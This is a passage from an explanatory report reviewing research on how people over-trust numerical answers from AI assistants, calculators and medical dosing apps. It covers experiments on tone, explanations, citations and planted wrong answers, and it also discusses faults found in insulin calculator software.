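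People make the same mistake with human advice. Levari and colleagues found that people thought advice was more helpful when it contained more suggestions, but the number of suggestions did not predict how much it helped them (reported in Carrier Management, 2022). Training may make this worse with assistants. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers tune models on human ratings and that raters tend to prefer wordy replies. A model can then learn to write at length whether or not its answers are right.

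### A confident tone

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording of the explanations, beginning some with "I am sure" and others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' confidence fell with each step down in stated certainty. So people do respond to expressed doubt, but the default explanations expressed too little of it.

To test wording that matched the model's confidence, the researchers reused the data from this experiment, in which participants had seen the three wordings regardless of how confident the model was. They kept only the cases where wording and confidence agreed: "not sure" with a low token probability, "somewhat sure" with a middling one and "sure" with a high one. In those cases both gaps narrowed for all three models, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. A warning that a dose is doubtful, for example,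 is more useful to someone who can look the dose up, and these participants had little knowledge to fall back on. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

This was a simulation, and nobody in it used an assistant whose wording was consistently reliable. It also needed token probabilities, which users of ordinary assistants don't see. A model's reported confidence may not be a good substitute, because it tracks the model's commitment to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026).

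A confident tone can make people less likely to report errors in an answer's reasoning, even when it doesn't make them agree more. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral scenario with a picture, a model's verdict and its reasoning. Phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" cut the odds that a participant reported an error in the reasoning by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed. Agreement probably held steady because people have moral views of their own. Most people have no view of their own about a dose of lamotrigine, so their agreement may well shift more, as confidence did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

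*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to see a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems certain. It also reports that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next.

### Shown reasoning

Kim and colleagues ran the clearest test of how explanations and sources affect reliance. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant named Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, three clickable links, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

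| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

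When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points, multiplying the odds of agreement by about 1.8 in the researchers' model. It also raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points. When Theta was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 28% of the time if it added an explanation.

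Reasoning can also expose an error. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. People still agreed with the answers 69.7% of the time in those cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. In one case, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about half, which refutes the answer. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so some of the 13.6-point difference could be due to the questions themselves.

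Palod and colleagues came closer to numerical work, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They assigned 25 people to each type of explanation, all of whom had finished high school and could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problem. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. When people saw a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a model writes before answering, they accepted 76% of right answers instead of 61%, but their acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to 55%. This is a weaker effect than the abstract describes, since it concludes that traces raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. A separate explanation defending the answer did worse, with people accepting 75% of right answers and about 58% of wrong ones. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of right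 answers and about 47% of wrong ones. Each group saw only about a hundred wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

Readers spot contradictions and invented details more often than missing steps. In the study by Park and colleagues, people reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with invented details, and only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound explanations. When a dose calculation leaves out kidney function, for example, it contains no false statement for the reader to catch.

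### Cited sources

Links were the only addition that both raised agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered agreement with its wrong ones. Without an explanation, the rise was 6 points and the drop was 10 points. Adding an explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up from 68% to 77%.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, even though fewer of them agreed with it.

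In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, so its answer was wrong too. One participant accepted the figure at first, then checked the sources, found the mistake and corrected it. The linked sources helped because the error was in a fact that people can look up, as errors in doses and tax allowances often are.

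The links in the main experiment were real and relevant, and most of the information behind them was accurate. Gemini's invented references, and the real but unsuitable source given for the defibrillator setting, would have reassured a reader just as much. How reliably a citation indicates an accurate answer therefore depends on the assistant, and a user can check only by opening the citation.

### When detail is a reasonable guide

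These features are still worth some attention. Among people, detail and confidence carry some information, and Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that someone who is confidently wrong may meet more scepticism later. With assistants, Palod and colleagues' results suggest that a full reasoning trace may help people recognise right answers without making them accept many more wrong ones. Detail also gives a user something to check. For example, a user can compare the medicine strength stated in a reply with the label on the bottle, but can't do this if the reply gives only a number of millilitres.

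Explanations may be worth having even when they increase overreliance. Suppose that Theta were right 95% of the time and that people accepted its answers at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 answers with sources but no explanation, they would accept 34 wrong ones and reject 253 right ones. With both, they would accept 38 wrong ones and reject 191 right ones. Adding explanations would therefore lead people to accept 62 more right answers and about four more wrong ones. That is a good trade for trivia, but a bad one if acting on a wrong answer is more than about 14 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it surely is for some drugs.

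### What a test with quantities would need

Most of this evidence comes from factual questions, multiple choice and moral judgements. These tasks don't capture how a dose can be slightly wrong or how a person can partly accept a figure. The cues probably work similarly for numbers, since a reader who doesn't know the answer has little else to judge it by, but the effect sizes may be quite different.

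A direct test would vary the size of the error and the exactness of the figure separately. This is difficult because rounding can itself introduce an error, as when 12.5 mL becomes 13 mL, which is 4% more. The experimenter would need many questions, some with round numbers as their true answers, so that participants couldn't learn to treat exact figures as correct. The explanation, tone and sources would also have to vary independently of error size and exactness. The best outcomes to record would be the amount people measure out and whether they read the label first, since trust ratings measure neither.

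Some participants could give an estimate first, so that the researchers could calculate the weight of advice, and others could skip this step, as many real users do. The description of the assistant would have to stay the same throughout. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which covered 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found that information suggesting how good the adviser was was more strongly related to how far people moved their estimates toward the advice than any other factor examined.

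The assistant's accuracy is the hardest thing to make realistic in an experiment. In the experiments by Kim, Palod and their colleagues, it was 50%, so each participant saw four wrong answers out of eight. At 95% accuracy, a participant would have to answer 80 questions to see four wrong answers, and would also see 76 right ones.

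## How often people notice a wrong number

Readers can judge a number by the tone, length and sources of the text around it, or by whether the number itself is about the right size. Calculators are a simple way to study the second kind of judgment, because they show only a figure, without any wording that could persuade the user.

### A calculator that gave wrong answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers to certain problems. They told students they were helping to test a tutoring program. In Study 1, 240 undergraduates in Louisiana each worked through six problems. For half of the students, the calculator added 15% to the results of the third and fifth problems and rounded to a whole number. It showed 60 instead of 52 for the third problem, 1994 − 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for the fifth, 6,766 ÷ 12.

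The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student retyped the whole calculation, or saw the wrong result but entered the correct answer. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction, 20 (21%) showed suspicion. For the division, 8 of 109 (7%) did. Among students whose calculator worked properly, fewer than 2% retyped the subtraction and nobody retyped the division, so nearly all of this behaviour was a reaction to the errors. When the program asked for feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students who had seen wrong results said they had been suspicious.

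Even 21% may be too high. The calculator gave the same wrong answer each time a student retyped the subtraction, so a student who checked, saw 60 again and accepted it still counts as suspicious. The figure also leaves out the 26 students who didn't use the calculator for the subtraction, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to the wrong result.

Perhaps a 15% error was too small to raise suspicion. In pilot tests with 61 people, the researchers tried errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120%, and only the 120% error raised suspicion substantially. Study 2, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, therefore added 120% to the same two results. It also included two problems on which the calculator broke a basic rule of arithmetic. Study 3 repeated this with 122 students and a small reward for good performance. The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator became suspicious.

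| Problem | Correct answer | Calculator showed | Study 2 | Study 3 (with reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Most students accepted a division result more than double the right answer, but most noticed when 1994 − 1942 came out as 114. Wording explains part of the difference. Half of the students saw the first two problems as bare sums, and the other half saw them as everyday questions, such as how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. In Study 2, the everyday wording multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. In Study 1, where the errors were 15%, it made no measurable difference. LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and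 found that the larger error raised suspicion with everyday wording but had no clear effect on bare sums. The number 114 stands out only as an age, and the 15% error gave 60, which is a plausible age for a grandmother.

In all three studies, students who did better on a 28-question test of number skills were more likely to become suspicious of the calculator's results. On the first two problems in the table, each extra correct answer on that test raised the odds of suspicion by 13% to 27%, depending on the study. Higher-scoring students still used the calculator as much as everyone else, even for easy sums. Students who had doubted its result on the third problem went on using it for later problems about as often as the others.

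The reward seems to have made students try harder, since those in Study 3 averaged 16.6 on the number skills test, compared with 14.4 in the earlier studies. But it didn't reliably make them more suspicious, as suspicion rose on two of the four problems and fell on the other two. This is only weak evidence that motivation doesn't matter, because the researchers compared separate groups of students instead of assigning the reward at random, and because the reward was small, a $5 gift card for 12 of the roughly 18 students who performed in the top 15%.

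### Comparing cars with a language model

A student who doubted the calculator could do the sum on paper, but people who doubt a fact such as the size of a car's boot have to look it up. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 90 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, a task that required looking up such facts. Each participant imagined running a delivery service and chose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, measured with the rear seats folded down. One group had a search engine that returned links. The other had a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and could not refer back to earlier questions.

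On the first four pairs, language model users decided faster than search users, with no measurable loss of accuracy. They chose correctly 95% of the time and search users 92%, a difference that could easily be chance. Over all five pairs, language model users took an average of 1.6 minutes per decision, compared with 3.4 minutes for search users.

The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give this car's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one. 93% of search users chose correctly on this pair, but only 47% of language model users did. The figure was a real measurement of the right car under the wrong condition, similar to the adult doses that the software collecting doses from drug labels filed as children's.

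Of the 51 people who used the language model, 24 (47%) received a correct answer and chose the right vehicle. The other 27 received a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong vehicle. Nobody who received a wrong answer caught the error, so the 47% success rate overstates how alert these users were. The true rate of catching errors could still be above zero, because the sample is small. If one in ten users caught such errors, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none among 27.

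The answer people got depended on how they phrased their questions. Thirty people asked a single question, and 23 of them received a wrong answer. Most of those 23 had pasted in the task's question, while most of the seven who received a correct answer had put it in their own words. All eleven people who asked four or more questions received correct answers. They had probably asked about one vehicle and one measurement at a time, which avoided the error without requiring them to notice it.

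The wrong figure was there to be noticed. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), describes it as an "abnormally small" cargo space, and it belonged to a large SUV. The participants had just compared four other pairs, so many of them had probably seen more normal figures. Yet nobody asked another question about that car's cargo space after seeing the wrong answer. Afterwards, users of the language model rated the reliability of their results as highly as search users did. (In a second experiment, colouring the doubtful figures led more people to ask again.)

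GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current assistant that searches the web may well answer the 4Runner question correctly. The users' behaviour is more likely to carry over to newer assistants. It also closely fits the definition of overreliance, because users could clearly have checked the answer. Nearly everyone who used an ordinary search engine found the right one within a few minutes.

### Tempting answers from an assistant

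The largest of these experiments tested reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven questions with numerical answers, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems for which a wrong answer quickly comes to mind. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

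Participants could use or ignore an assistant running on GPT-4o, which appeared beside the questions. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It stated both confidently, with a short explanation. GPT-4o is now old too, but its age matters less here than the model's age did in the car experiment, because the researchers planted the wrong answers.

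In Study 1, with 359 people in a laboratory, those with access to the assistant consulted it on 52.8% of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was right. Of all the questions the assistant would have answered wrongly, including those on which people didn't consult it, they followed the wrong answer on about 42% (0.528 × 0.798).

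The next table shows how often people answered correctly. Its last two columns include people who had the assistant available but didn't use it.

| | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In Study 1, people followed the assistant's wrong answers about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because more than half of the answers people gave without the assistant were also wrong, and many people would have reached the planted answer alone. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. If all of that drop came from questions on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 percentage points, which means the assistant turned a right answer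 into a wrong one about one time in four.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The follow rate doesn't show how much people scrutinised the answer. Someone might work out that the ball costs 10 cents, open the chat, see 10 cents and feel reassured. They made their own estimate, but it was wrong in the same way as the assistant's.

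The assistant also made people more confident. In Study 1, those who had it reported 77% confidence in their answers overall, compared with 65% for those who didn't, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who had faced more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In Study 3, people rated their confidence after every question, and the average was 82% with the assistant available and 78% without it. Their confidence did not differ reliably between questions the assistant got right and those it got wrong. Still, a rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds that the person's answer was correct.

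#### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without the assistant, the time limit cut correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not reliably change how often people followed the assistant's wrong answers (74.6% without it, 72.3% with it). Shaw and Nave also combined the three studies and looked at every case in which someone consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer. Under time pressure, people rejected the answer and found the right one in only 6% of these cases, about 12 points lower than without time pressure. Those who rejected a wrong answer were also more likely to end up with another wrong one when under time pressure.

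In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without incentives or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

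The study combined financial incentives with feedback, so it is unclear which helped. The feedback also revealed that the assistant was often wrong, which someone asking about a dose or a tax bill may never find out. Much of the improvement had little to do with the assistant, since people also did much better on the one question they had to answer without it. Compared with that question, a wrong answer from the assistant lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the ordinary group and 19 points in the group with incentives and feedback. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign here that incentives and feedback reduced the damage from wrong answers.

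In the combined data, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to accept wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to accept them. The reasoning result is similar to the one for number skills in the calculator studies.

Assistants may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. Its questions were not mainly numerical, so the effect may not extend to doses or totals. If it does, it would matter because someone who admits to not knowing a dose has a reason to read the label or call a pharmacist.

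### What a person needs in order to notice

To notice that a figure is wrong, a person needs some idea of what it should be that doesn't come from the source of the figure. If someone thinks a grandmother could be anywhere from 45 to 100 years old, an age of 114 will look wrong to them, but a wrong age of 60 will look fine however carefully they read it. The everyday version of the division problem asked for the price of a credit hour. Many students have no expected range for that price, so even a result of 1,240 may not look odd to them.

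They could have worked out a range with a little arithmetic, without finding the exact answer. Twelve times 600 is 7,200, which is more than 6,766, so 6,766 ÷ 12 must be less than 600. That rules out both 648 and 1,240. For 1994 − 1942, 60 is too high because 1942 + 60 is 2002. The last digits also rule out 60, since 4 − 2 = 2 means the answer must end in 2. And 0.5 × 0.9 is half of 0.9, so it can't be 3.45.

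Checking whether a number is plausible is a skill that people seldom use unprompted. Research cited by LaCour and colleagues found that students almost never estimate an answer before calculating it and tend not to evaluate it afterwards. They rely on noticing when a result looks strange. Everyday wording probably helps because it reminds people of what they already know about ages or prices.

Most questions to an assistant are about everyday things, which should help in the same way, but only if the person knows the quantity involved. If an assistant said a small bedroom needed 80 litres of paint instead of 8, many people would picture the tins and doubt it. They would have nothing similar to picture for a tenfold error in the micrograms of an unfamiliar medicine. Someone who had taken 50 micrograms daily for years would probably notice 500, but someone starting the medicine would not.

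Plausibility checks are also limited by the precision of a person's own estimate, however skilled the person is. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, only errors larger than that will stand out reliably. The checks therefore work well for misplaced decimal points, which change a figure tenfold, and for confusion between milligrams and micrograms, which changes it a thousandfold. They often miss a value that belongs to a slightly different case. The parent with the stronger bottle of paracetamol needed 6 mL and was told 12.5 mL, and both are ordinary volumes of children's medicine. A tax bill based on last year's allowance may be only a few per cent out. Checking the label or the tax office's website would reveal these errors.

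A correct figure can also look absurd. The answer to the question about rice on a 361-point Go board has 109 digits, and someone who trusted only their instincts would reject it. Here too, a rough calculation is more reliable. Ten doublings multiply a number by about 1,000, so 360 doublings multiply it by about 1,000 thirty-six times, which already gives 109 digits.

The expectation works best if people form it before they see the answer, because a figure on the screen can pull their own estimate toward it. This is one reason to ask users to estimate first. The expectation also has to be independent of the answer. A second assistant's answer may not be, as the matching wrong doses of local anaesthetic showed. In the bat and ball problem, even the person's own first guess isn't an independent check, because it is wrong for the same reason as the planted answer. The person could catch both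 errors by adding up the two prices.

### Frequent errors and low stakes

These experiments, like the ones on explanations and sources, contain far more errors than a good assistant makes. The calculator was wrong on two sums out of six in Study 1, and Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time. People might notice errors at a different rate when an assistant is nearly always right.

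The experiments probably overstate how often people would notice a wrong number from a good assistant, though they might understate it. The calculator's first wrong result came after two correct ones, and the 4Runner error came after four comparisons that had mostly gone well, so participants had no reason to expect either error. Shaw and Nave's participants did each see several wrong answers, which should have made them warier if they had noticed, but those without feedback showed no reliable loss of confidence as the wrong answers added up. Automation complacency should also be worse with an assistant that is usually right.

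High error rates do distort the overall balance of benefit and harm. In Shaw and Nave's first study, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, then

average change in accuracy = 25.2 × *p* − 14.3 × (1 − *p*)

The change in accuracy is zero when *p* is about 0.36. If people used an assistant that was right 95% of the time in the same way, their accuracy would rise by about 23 points. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found a similar result in ten datasets on other decisions. The AI was right 77% of the time, and its correct advice helped more than its wrong advice hurt, even though people were poor at telling the two apart. So these results don't show that people should avoid assistants. As with Theta's explanations, though, the harm can outweigh the benefit where a wrong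 answer has serious consequences.

A harder objection is that the participants had little to lose. The students took part for course credit, and the car buyers earned a flat $4 and didn't actually buy cars. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answers, but reply that random assignment would spread such people evenly between the groups. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because participants could only repeat an answer if their tool gave one, and the search engine returned links. Some of the gap between 47% and 93% could reflect a lack of effort that would disappear if real money were at stake.

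Shaw and Nave's third study suggests that incentives help when they come with feedback, although far less is at stake with a 20-cent incentive than with a child's medicine. People with more at stake can also read the bottle, call a pharmacist or open another website, options that the experiments withheld or didn't encourage. Shaw and Nave, for example, told their online participants not to use outside help. But people who ask about medicines may be ill, tired or in a hurry, and successful corrections were rarer under the time limit in Study 2. High stakes also don't guarantee a useful check. Bowen Wan checked her schedule largely with the program that had produced it.

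Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. The same is true of the calculator and car studies. None of the three studies measured how often people catch a wrong dose or tax figure at home, where they may have the right number on a label or letter.

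## What dosing calculators prevent and what they get wrong

Accepting a calculator's answers was a mistake for students whose calculator was programmed to give wrong ones, but it prevents errors when the calculator works. A dosing calculator is software that applies a fixed formula to entered values, such as body weight, and returns a dose. Randomised trials have compared such software with clinicians' usual methods of working out doses, and they show how many errors a good tool prevents and which ones remain.

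### Emergency drugs for a simulated child

Children's doses depend on body weight, so a paramedic treating a child has to convert milligrams per kilogram into a syringe volume, often in a hurry. Siebert, Bloudeau and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of a Mobile App on Prehospital Medication Errors*, had 150 Swiss paramedics treat a manikin representing an 18-month-old in cardiac arrest. Each prepared four drugs. A researcher told them the child's weight, 12 kg, and repeated it for every drug. Seventy-four paramedics, chosen at random, got an app called PedAMINES and five minutes of training, while the other 76 used their usual methods.

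Paramedics made errors in 191 of 304 doses (62.8%) with the usual methods and in 17 of 296 (5.7%) with the app. An error meant a dose more than 10% off, a need for help with the calculation, or a wrong dilution of the last drug, sodium bicarbonate. That drug was the hardest to prepare, and all 76 paramedics without the app got it wrong, compared with 5 of the 74 with the app. The app also saved an average of 47 seconds per drug.

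Large errors still occurred with the app. Eight doses prepared with it were too high, compared with 42 prepared without it. The worst of the eight was ten times the prescribed amount, the size of error that a misplaced decimal point produces. The typical overdose was larger with the app, at 175% above the prescribed dose compared with 63% without it. With only eight cases, this difference could be chance. Or the app may have prevented the small errors of hurried arithmetic but not slips in entering a value or filling a syringe, which can be any size.

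*Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors* (Martínez-Serrano, Ruiz-Rojo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in Spain of PEDIDOSIS, an app the researchers had developed themselves. They asked 105 nurses to give five doses to a simulated child of 8 kg. Nurses gave a wrong dose 51.5% of the time with their usual methods and 26.4% of the time with the app. These figures count any deviation from the correct dose, however small, which may be why the result looks much weaker than the Swiss one.

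| Size of the error | Usual methods | With PEDIDOSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Any deviation | 51.5% | 26.4% |
| More than 10% | 36.2% | 15.5% |
| 25% or more | 18.5% | 5.7% |

PEDIDOSIS cut dosing errors of more than 10% by somewhat more than half. In the Swiss trial, PedAMINES cut errors of that size by about 90%, from 56.6% of doses to 5.4%.

Noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, accounted for 49 of the 70 wrong doses with PEDIDOSIS. Nurses had to dilute it and run the mixture through a pump at 8 mL an hour. The first prescription was 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, so the right strength was

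0.1 × 8 kg × 60 minutes ÷ 8 mL = 6 micrograms per mL

All the nurses with the app set the pump correctly, so their errors were in the mixture. Many of these errors were trivial. In both groups, the middle half of the mixtures contained between 5.9 and 6 micrograms per mL, and a strength of 5.9 counts as a wrong dose despite being less than 2% too weak. It probably counts twice, because the second noradrenaline dose took a median of five seconds, which is long enough to change the pump's speed but not to make a new mixture. But 15 doses were off by 25% or more, even though the app displayed how much to draw up and how far to dilute it.

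The nurses without the app could use an ordinary calculator, so the app's advantage went beyond arithmetic. An ordinary calculator leaves the user to choose the formula and look up the drug's concentration. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* (Stake-Nilsson, Almstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed three studies of students who took dosing tests with an ordinary calculator. In one, calculator use was associated with fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Of the other two, one found a slight improvement and the other found no difference. A dosing app also supplies the formula. In Krohn-Grimberghe's tests, supplying the formula was also what raised language models' scores the most.

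### Anaesthetists and assistants on the same ten patients

Stefani, Fubini and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Impact of a Mobile App (LoAD Calc)*, tested an app that calculates the maximum safe dose of local anaesthetics. Fifty anaesthetists at Geneva University Hospitals, where the app was developed, each worked out doses for ten described patients. Half used LoAD Calc for the first time, and half used their usual methods. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* tested ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on the same ten patients in June 2024, so the results can be compared.

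Anaesthetists exceeded the safe maximum dose in 79.2% of answers with their usual methods and in 12.0% with the app. With either method, they took about as long and about 10% of answers were too low.

The first figure depends heavily on what counts as safe. The researchers took the limit from the app's own rules, which they call very restrictive. The rules often replace a heavy patient's actual weight with an ideal weight for their height. They also cut the dose by 20% for one risk factor, such as pregnancy or kidney failure, and by 30% for two or more. An anaesthetist who follows looser guidance would often exceed that limit. But the researchers also applied a much simpler limit, a fixed number of milligrams per kilogram of the patient's actual weight, and anaesthetists without the app still exceeded it in 38.0% of answers.

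| | Above the app's limit | Above the limit for actual weight alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists, usual methods | 79.2% | 38.0% |
| Anaesthetists with LoAD Calc | 12.0% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT, 2024 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Copilot, 2024 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The assistants' rows show their published answers scored against the trial's limits. The original study used limits about 1 mL stricter and counted six of Copilot's nine answers as unsafe. Each assistant answered only once, and both models are long out of date. Still, the assistants did about as well as specialists without the app and far worse than specialists with it.

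Five of ChatGPT's ten answers exactly match the dose limit for the patient's actual weight. For four of those five patients, the stricter rules gave a lower dose because of age, illness, other medicines or build. ChatGPT seems to have done the usual multiplication correctly but left out these adjustments.

The 30 overdoses among app users must have come from entering a patient's details wrongly or reporting the result wrongly, because the trial counted a dose as too high only if it exceeded the app's own result for that patient by more than about 1 mL. Stefani and colleagues suspect that the most extreme answers came from confusing milligrams with millilitres. LoAD Calc displays a volume in millilitres, but half of the questions asked for milligrams. With a 5 mg/mL solution, for example, 20 mL contains 100 mg, so someone who types 100 into a box for millilitres enters five times the right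 dose.

Six of the 25 app users gave at least one extreme answer, and those six gave half of the 30 overdoses. When the researchers excluded everyone who had given an extreme answer, the overdose rate with the app fell to 7.9%.

App users rated their confidence in their method at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the others. On average they were right to be more confident. But each gave only one rating, at the end, so we can't tell whether the people who mixed up the units doubted those answers.

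### Insulin calculators in app stores

Hospitals built the apps in these trials with care. In 2013, anyone could publish a dosing calculator in an app store, and many people did. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, tested all 46 English-language insulin calculators that they could find and run. People with diabetes use these to decide how much insulin to take with a meal. Most of the apps used a formula like this one:

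dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate factor + (blood glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity factor

Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate for a particular person and lowers their blood glucose by 2 mmol/L. (These figures are only an illustration.) They are about to eat 60 g, their glucose is 10 and their target is 6:

60 ÷ 10 + (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 8 units

The researchers obtained the formula for 21 apps, and 18 of those applied it correctly. Most of the faults came before or after the calculation. Of the 46 apps, 42 (91%) failed to check that all the entered numbers were plausible, and 27 gave a dose even when a value was missing. Thirteen treated a missing glucose reading as zero. In the example, that changes the second part of the formula to (0 − 6) ÷ 2, and the app recommends 3 units for a meal that needs 6 before any correction. Of the 19 apps with a "calculate" button, 14 left the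 old dose on the screen after the user changed an input.

Apps from the United States used a carbohydrate factor in grams per unit of insulin, while most from Germany used the inverse. Half of the apps did not make clear which form they used. Confusing the two always leads to too much insulin, according to Huckvale and colleagues.

In all, 31 apps (67%) had at least one fault that could make them display an inappropriate dose even if the user entered everything correctly. The 67% is not the share of doses that were wrong, and the study did not look for injuries.

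Calculators for doctors did much better at about the same time. Bierbrier, Lo and Wu (2014), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Smartphone Medical Calculation Apps*, ran 1,240 calculations on 14 apps and found 98.6% correct. But eight of the apps made the same mistake in a score for severe liver disease, because they didn't cap one of the blood values. For one test patient, this raised the predicted risk of death from 52.6% to 71.3%. A doctor who compared two of these apps could have seen the same wrong score on both.

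These results are old, and later assessments only partly update them. Pathak, Bain and Pacifici (2020), in *4230 An App a Day*, looked up 71 diabetes apps in the US regulator's databases and found that 16 were regulated. *Glycaemic control apps for diabetes* reports that Australia's regulator independently assessed glucose meters with built-in dose calculators but did not require even a basic assessment for apps that did the same job. A later evaluation, *Functions of mHealth Diabetes Apps That Enable the Provision of Pharmaceutical Care*, reports that three popular apps included insulin calculators and that researchers had tested one of these in clinical studies. These assessments concern oversight and features, so they don't show whether today's calculators handle a missing glucose reading any better.

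### Two faults in tools that people relied on

People who use insulin calculators mostly take the doses the calculators recommend. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 25 people used two versions of a calculator, and with each version the typical participant took about 90% of their insulin doses exactly as recommended.

Late in 2023, Insulet found a fault in the Android app that controls its Omnipod 5 insulin pump. If a user typed ".2" to request 0.2 units, the app dropped the decimal point and displayed 2 units, and if the user typed ".20", it could display 20. The pump could then deliver 10 to 100 times the intended dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the recall its most serious classification. Users had reported two injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*. Insulet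 released a corrected version in December.

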